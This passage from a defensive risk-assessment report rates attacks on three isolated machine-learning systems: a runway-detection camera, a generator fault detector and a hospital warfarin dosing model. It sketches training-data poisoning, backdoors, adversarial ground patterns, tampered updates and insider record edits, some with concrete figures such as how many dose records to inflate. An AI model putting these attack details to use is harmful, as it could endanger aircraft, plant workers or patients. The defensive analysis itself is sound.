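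Most owners don't divide write access finely enough. CISA describes permissions for individual data points inside a controller, so that a person or program can read one value and change another. The generator's contractor needs to calibrate his sensor, but he doesn't need to edit stored readings, let alone the recordings of real faults that the owner uses to test the alarm. In CISA's own generator example from December 2025, the owner also logs all access and changes to the collected data.

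A cryptographic hash is a checksum for which nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same value. Storing hashes would defeat the attack that swaps the pictures behind old web addresses. If the list's compilers had stored a hash of each picture, the developer could reject every picture that no longer matched. The check would also reject some harmless pictures, such as those a website had resized.

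A digital signature adds proof of who approved the data. It shows that the data has not changed since signing, but not that it was sound when it was signed. Suppose the plant signs each reading as it enters the database, and the contractor has produced 50 false readings of 112 by shaking the sensor. All 50 get valid signatures, and they would even if the sensor itself signed them. A signature on bad data can make matters worse if an assessor takes it as a reason to stop checking.

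Independent label checks work by sampling. If someone has mislabelled 50 of 1,000 fault records, an engineer who relabels 60 at random has about a 96% chance of including at least one of the 50. If an attacker has instead planted 250 mislabelled records among a million to create a backdoor, relabelling 1,000 gives only a 22% chance of including any. Even then, the engineer might find a single wrong label and take it for an ordinary mistake. A sample with no wrong labels is therefore good evidence against crude label flipping but poor evidence against backdoors. The checker should also not see the original label, since people tend to agree with an answer they have already read.

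Protected collection starts at the sensor. The owner can lock the casing, have a second person present during servicing, or compare the readings with those from a sensor that someone else maintains. Nobody can take these precautions along the whole route of a car that learns from public roads, so the developer has to rely more on comparing many independent recordings of the same place.

Data collected in service needs the same protection if the developer will use it for retraining. EASA requires applicants to identify the data they need to record to monitor safety, and wants proper means of ensuring its integrity. It also expects new guidance on which AI-related design information companies must keep and make accessible. Without those records, an investigator years later may be unable to tell which images trained the landing system.

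An assessor can accept a controlled source as mitigation for poisoning when the controls cover everything that shaped the parameters, including the pre-trained model, which the owner usually does not control, and the test data, which should be controlled separately. At least one check should not depend on the people who collected the data. These conditions are inferences from the limits in the table, since the guidance lists good practices but does not specify when they suffice.

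### Conditions for accepting isolation

The table gives five conditions for accepting isolation, and separates what the regulators and agencies state from what follows by inference.

| Condition | Stated | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The owner enforces and tests the boundary | EASA: applicants must verify that security controls work. CISA: segmented networks remain vulnerable without continuous validation | A network diagram alone is not enough evidence |
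| The assessment covers the whole life cycle | EASA: companies should assess design, production and operation | Isolation in service earns no credit for anything that happened before installation |
| The owner controls exceptions | CISA: owners should restrict and audit removable media, and limit and monitor access by third parties | An unrecorded exception puts the acceptance in doubt |
| Each remaining channel has its own assessment | EASA: applicants must identify and address specific threats from the use of machine learning | Closing one channel does not lower the risk from another |
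| The system stays safe if the boundary fails | EASA: systems should fail safely under unforeseen attacks. CISA: defenders should assume a breach | The safety case should hold with an attacker inside |

Testing a network's boundary is difficult. CISA warns that active scanning, in which a program contacts every device on a network, can knock old equipment offline. Automated tools may also miss some devices in an air-gapped or highly segmented network. The owner may have to wait for a planned shutdown, listen to the traffic without sending any, or trace the cables by hand. A stand-alone device is easier to test because an engineer can open the casing and look for ports and radio chips.

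Many plants would fail on their exceptions to isolation, such as the drives and laptops that people connect to the system. CISA wants owners to encrypt data on removable media, verify signatures before granting access, authorise and audit the use of drives, and train the staff who handle them. For third parties, it prefers technical controls to manual ones, so a locked port is better than a sign asking visitors not to use it. An assessor can ask for the record of every drive and laptop that staff connected in the past year and compare it with the computers' own logs. If connections in the logs are missing from the record, the owner does not know how isolated the system is.

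The last condition is the most demanding, and an assessor could reasonably apply it in proportion to the harm a breach could cause. A well-maintained air gap may be enough if the worst result is an early bearing replacement. If someone could die, the owner should have a safeguard that still works after an attacker gets in, such as the separate vibration limit suggested earlier.

Suppose the generator's model is frozen, runs on an air-gapped server, and receives a new version from the vendor once a year on a signed drive. After testing the boundary, an assessor could accept isolation as the mitigation for remote queries and for false readings sent from outside networks. The vendor would still have to provide evidence about its training data, and the plant would need a procedure for checking the drive. The rating for the contractor's access to the sensor would not change, because the air gap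 does not affect that access. A record that covers each route separately is longer than "air-gapped: low risk", but it lets the next assessor see what the owner has shown.

Acceptance should also end when the system changes. CISA recommends that engineering, safety, operations and maintenance staff formally review every change, with a full backup before and after the change. The review catches changes that staff might not think of as security matters. If the vendor adds a mobile modem to diagnose faults remotely, the plant no longer has the air gap that the assessor accepted, even if staff leave the modem switched off for most of the year.

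## Which attacks matter in three isolated systems?

Different attacks matter for a runway camera on a small aircraft, a fault detector in a power plant and a dosing model in a hospital, even though an owner could describe all three as isolated. The ratings are illustrative judgements, not results from tests of real products, and another assessor could defend different scores.

Every table uses the impact levels, points and risk matrix of the road-vehicle standard ISO/SAE 21434 so that the systems can be compared, although a real aircraft assessment would follow AMC 20-42. The feasibility column adds up the points for time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment, in that order. More points mean a harder attack. These scores already account for isolation, so isolation doesn't reduce the risk a second time. The last column gives the residual risk on a scale from 1 to 5, with the risk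 before the remaining mitigation in brackets.

### A runway camera with no data link

The first system follows EASA's concept paper, whose visual landing use case describes a product by the company Daedalean. A camera on the aircraft's nose films the view ahead, and a neural network finds the four corners of the runway. Ordinary software then works out how far the aircraft is from the correct glide path. The pilot sees the result on a display, next to an enlarged picture of the runway with the corners marked.

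The developer freezes the model before flight, and we add the assumption that the system has no data link. The system is still not completely sealed, because EASA's list of functions includes receiving GPS and terrain data. GPS signals arrive by radio, and someone has to load the terrain data, so a real assessment would need a row for each.

Since EASA says the system can contribute to hazardous failures, any attack that misplaces the runway starts as severe.

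| Attack | Route | Severity | Feasibility | Effect of isolation | Remaining mitigation | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered runway surroundings | Paint, sheets or panels that the camera sees | Severe | Medium (4+6+0+4+4 = 18) | None | The pilot's own view; the marked corners; outputs that switch off when uncertain | 2 (was 4) |
| Tampered training images | A labeller or data supplier, before installation | Severe | Medium (4+3+7+4+0 = 18) | None | Checksums, independent labelling, separate test images | 3 (was 4) |
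| Unit bought or removed for study | Purchase, theft or a crashed aircraft | Moderate (financial) | Medium (4+6+0+1+4 = 15) | None once the attacker has the unit | Tamper-resistant hardware | 2 (was 2) |

Isolation makes no difference to any of the three, but it does block remote tampering with the image between the camera and the model. Li, Angelov and colleagues (2024) tested runway models against seven digital attacks of this kind in *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*. Their own model's average error on real images rose only from 26.3% to 29.0%, while the competing models got much worse. But they trained the model on images altered by the same methods they tested it with, so an attacker with a different method might do better. In an aircraft without a data link, that attacker would first have to get at the wiring or the processor.

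#### Could a pattern on the ground work?

The closest physical tests concern vehicles seen from the air, and their conclusions differ. For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues filmed a Jeep in the Californian desert from a drone, mostly from 400 feet, and found printed patches "entirely ineffective". They caution that they tried only a small part of the possible settings. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) calls such attacks a realistic threat, although their success depended on lighting, weather, season and distance.

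*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows the whole model. In simulation, strips laid around the vehicle worked best, reducing the detector's confidence that a vehicle was present by 85.51%. In physical tests, a pattern on the vehicle's roof worked better than the strips because it stayed in view. If the same holds for runways, marking the runway itself would work better than marking the grass beside it, but airport staff would be more likely to notice.

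The pattern would also have to be very large. The runway images in Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues' *LARD 2.0* (2026), a public dataset for landing systems, are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60 degrees. With such a camera, an object 1 km away has to be about 11 m wide to fill 10 pixels. From an aircraft on a 3-degree approach, the ground appears almost edge-on, so a flat pattern would have to be more than 200 m long to fill 10 pixels in height. A sharper camera would pick up smaller patterns, and an upright panel would avoid the shallow-angle problem, but an 11 m panel next to a runway would be an obvious obstacle. The score therefore includes 4 points each for opportunity and equipment.

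The danger also depends on how far the attacker shifts the runway. Suppose the guidance aims for a point 305 m beyond the start of the runway, the reference point that Bougacha and colleagues use. On a 3-degree path, the aircraft crosses the start of the runway at a height of about 16 m. If the model places the whole runway 100 m too close, the aircraft crosses at about 11 m. The attacker needs a shift of more than 305 m to bring the aircraft down short of the runway, and a pilot flying in daylight should see a shift that large.

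The attacker also has to keep the marked corners looking right on the display and avoid triggering the uncertainty check, which would disable the guidance. If this takes six months instead of one, the time score rises from 4 to 17 and the total to 31, which is very low feasibility. But if someone published a working pattern, a proficient person might repeat the attack within a week. The total would then be 1+3+0+4+4 = 12, and the risk would be 5.

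#### The labeller and the bought unit

Daedalean's development process makes poisoning harder. The company stores its images on its own infrastructure with checksums, several people label and check the corners independently, and a separate group prepares the test images. A dishonest labeller would have to get false corners past a colleague, which raises the opportunity score from 4 to 10.

Two other measures in the use case help less than they seem to, because a backdoored model could still pass the ordinary performance tests. Training may run on cloud computers, and Daedalean protects against interference there by preserving data integrity and by verifying the finished model, whatever happened during training. The company also trains the model repeatedly on different subsets of the data to check that no small part has too much influence.

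Studying a bought unit injures nobody, so the third row covers only the commercial loss. The effect on safety is already in the first row, where the attacker scores 0 points for knowledge because they own a unit. An attacker without a unit could still practise on the runway models that Bougacha and colleagues released. If that attacker scored 3 points for knowledge instead of 0, the total would be 21 and the initial risk would be 3 instead of 4.

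#### If the training images come from the public web

Suppose the developer uses LARD 2.0 instead of data from its own flights. The dataset contains around 110,000 images from three online map services and two flight simulators, and a program calculates the labels from the coordinates of the runway corners. Bougacha and colleagues took these coordinates from an open database, where they were usually wrong by a few metres. They corrected the coordinates separately for each image source, using a detector they had trained on 500 hand-labelled pictures of runway markings.

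Someone who altered a corrected coordinate could mislabel up to 30 images of that runway from one source. A developer who repeated the correction would probably discover the change, but one who only downloaded the finished dataset would not.

An outsider can now attempt an attack that previously required an insider, and the information they need is all public. The score is 4+6+0+4+0 = 14, so the initial risk is still 4. But the mitigation is weaker because no second person marks the corners, so the residual risk from tampered training images rises from 3 to 4. The other two rows stay the same.

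### A generator fault detector retrained every month

The second system extends CISA's fictional generator. The plant retrains an anomaly detector each month on its own records, using a server with no outside connection, and a technician brings in software updates on a USB drive. CISA's example doesn't include the retraining schedule or the drive.

CISA's assessment counts the project as a success if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15% and equipment effectiveness improves by 10%. An attacker who suppressed the alarms could improve all three figures for a while, since staff would stop the generator less often and replace fewer parts. An owner who tracked only these figures might mistake the effects of an attack for success until the generator broke. The assessment also requires "reliable predictive failure detection", but sets no figure for missed faults.

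| Attack | Route | Severity | Feasibility | Effect of isolation | Remaining mitigation | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow manipulation of readings | The sensor contractor adds false readings before each retraining | Severe | High (1+3+3+1+0 = 8) | Stops outsiders, but not the contractor | Tests on locked fault recordings; separate vibration limit | 2 (was 5) |
| Tampered update | An altered file on the USB drive | Severe | Medium (4+6+3+1+0 = 14) | Blocks network delivery, but makes the drive necessary | Vendor's signature; the same tests and limit | 1 (was 4) |
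| Suppressed alarm | The contractor damps the vibration sensor | Severe | High (0+3+3+1+0 = 7) | None | Separate vibration limit | 3 (was 5) |
| False alarms | Someone near the generator shakes the sensor | Moderate (operational) | High (0+0+0+1+0 = 1) | None | Confirmation from a second kind of sensor | 2 (was 3) |

For slow manipulation, the table's time score counts only the attacker's working time. In the earlier alarm example, the contractor needed three rounds of retraining to hide the worn bearing, which would take three months here. He would spend most of those months waiting, which takes no effort, and work for less than a week. Counting all three months would give 17 points for time, a total of 24 and an initial risk of only 3.

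A separate vibration limit, with its own sensor and a different technician, reduces the harm most. It lowers the worst result from a death to an unplanned outage, rated moderate in the table. The limit doesn't restore the 30 days' warning, so the plant still loses production while it waits for parts.

Tests on locked fault recordings would expose slow manipulation unless the contractor also changed the recordings, so this attack is difficult for him. The tests wouldn't reveal a damped sensor, because the detector itself still works. That is why the suppressed alarm, the simplest way to hide a fault, has the highest residual risk in the table.

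False alarms could also cancel the benefit the plant wanted from the detector. Suppose the generator used to be out of service for 100 hours a year, so that meeting CISA's target would save 25 hours. If each false alarm stops the generator for a five-hour inspection, five false alarms a year would cancel that saving. Staff can avoid some of these stops when a temperature reading contradicts the vibration alarm, unless the attacker can reach the temperature sensor too.

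The update's remaining protection depends mainly on the signature. Someone who alters the file now needs the vendor's signing key, which brings the score to 4+6+11+10+0 = 31. The points don't suit ordinary malware, because they measure the effort an attacker spends on this plant. The owner should count the malware risk separately and estimate it from how often scans find infected files.

#### If retraining stops

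If the owner freezes the detector, the contractor can no longer poison it through the sensor and would have to reach the stored records or the finished model. This attack scores 27 (4+6+7+10+0), which counts as very difficult, and the residual risk of slow manipulation falls from 2 to 1.

The other three ratings don't change. The contractor can still damp the sensor, so the highest residual risk at the plant remains 3. If the owner stopped retraining purely for security, the model would make more ordinary errors as the generator aged, and only the harder of the contractor's two methods would be blocked. It would probably be better to keep retraining and have someone check each new version against the locked recordings before approving it.

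### A dosing model on a closed hospital network

The third system is hypothetical and uses figures from the warfarin examples. Doctors and pharmacists open a patient's record, the model recommends a weekly dose of the blood thinner, and a member of staff approves the dose. The hospital retrains the model once a year on 2,644 patient records. Nobody outside the hospital can connect to the system.

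| Attack | Route | Severity | Feasibility | Effect of isolation | Remaining mitigation | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of patient data | A staff member uses queries to infer a genetic marker | Major (privacy) | High (1+3+3+0+0 = 7) | Blocks queries from outside | The model takes values only from the record; staff review query logs | 3 (was 4) |
| Altered record in use | A staff member changes one field before the model calculates a dose | Severe | High (0+0+3+1+0 = 4) | Blocks changes from outside | Blood tests read from the laboratory's own system; log of changes | 4 (was 5) |
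| Altered training records | A staff member changes many past doses before retraining | Severe | Medium (4+3+3+4+0 = 14) | Blocks changes from outside | Comparison with last year's model and with pharmacy records | 3 (was 4) |

Only staff who can query the model but can't see the genetic results pose a disclosure risk. If two genes are unknown and each has three variants, the attacker has nine combinations to try, so a daily limit of 50 queries wouldn't stop the attack.

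It would help more if staff couldn't type in the values themselves. A patient's genes don't change, so there is little reason to request the same patient's dose with nine genetic combinations. But if the model is a linear formula with ten inputs, a staff member who can see the full records and exact doses of 11 sufficiently different patients could copy it. They could then test combinations for a twelfth patient on their own computer, where the hospital has no logs.

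Changing a record is easier and more dangerous. In the earlier example, the model recommended 21 mg a week for patients with the A/A variant and 45 mg for those with G/G. Changing that one field from A/A to G/G would more than double the dose. A range check wouldn't catch it because 45 mg is normal for other patients.

Regular blood tests should reveal that the dose is too high, but an attacker who can edit the record may also be able to edit the test results in it, so the doctor has to read the results from the laboratory's own system. The attacker would then need access to both systems, which gives a score of 1+3+3+10+0 = 17. The residual risk is still 4, the highest of the three.

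An attacker hardly needs the model here, since the same access might let them change the prescription directly. The hospital should concentrate on controlling who can edit records and prescriptions. Those controls would also catch typing mistakes, which are probably much more common than sabotage.

Altering the training records takes more work but affects more people. Suppose 30% of the 2,644 patients, about 793 people, have the A/A variant, and the model learns their average weekly dose. To raise that average by 5 mg, an attacker could add 40 mg to the recorded weekly dose of each of 99 patients, because 99 × 40 / 793 ≈ 5. Every future A/A patient would then get a recommendation of 26 mg a week instead of 21.

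The hospital can look for this by running the old and new models on the same locked set of patients. An unexplained 5 mg increase in one genetic group would stand out, even if the average for all patients rose by only 1.5 mg. Pharmacy records would then show which past doses were false.

#### If the vendor gets a maintenance link

Now suppose the vendor can log in remotely to the server that runs the model, but not to the patient records. Someone who steals the vendor's password can query the model directly, without the restrictions on the hospital's own screens. The score for this route is 1+6+3+1+0 = 11, so the residual risk of disclosure rises from 3 to 4. The two ratings for altered records stay the same because the vendor's login doesn't give access to the records.

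The link also requires a new row, because an intruder could replace the model and change the recommendations for every patient. At 4+6+3+1+0 = 14 points, this attack has medium feasibility and a risk of 4 before any new mitigation.

The hospital could keep the link switched off except during arranged sessions, with a staff member watching. This makes the opportunity difficult, which adds 9 points to both scores. The risk of disclosure through the link falls to 2, so the staff member's route, at 3, again sets the rating. The risk of a replaced model falls to 3.

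These scores don't reflect how many people could attempt an attack. Before the link existed, an attacker had to work at the hospital or get inside it. Now anyone who obtains the vendor's password can attack during a session. The assessor should record that change even though the disclosure rating has returned to its earlier level.
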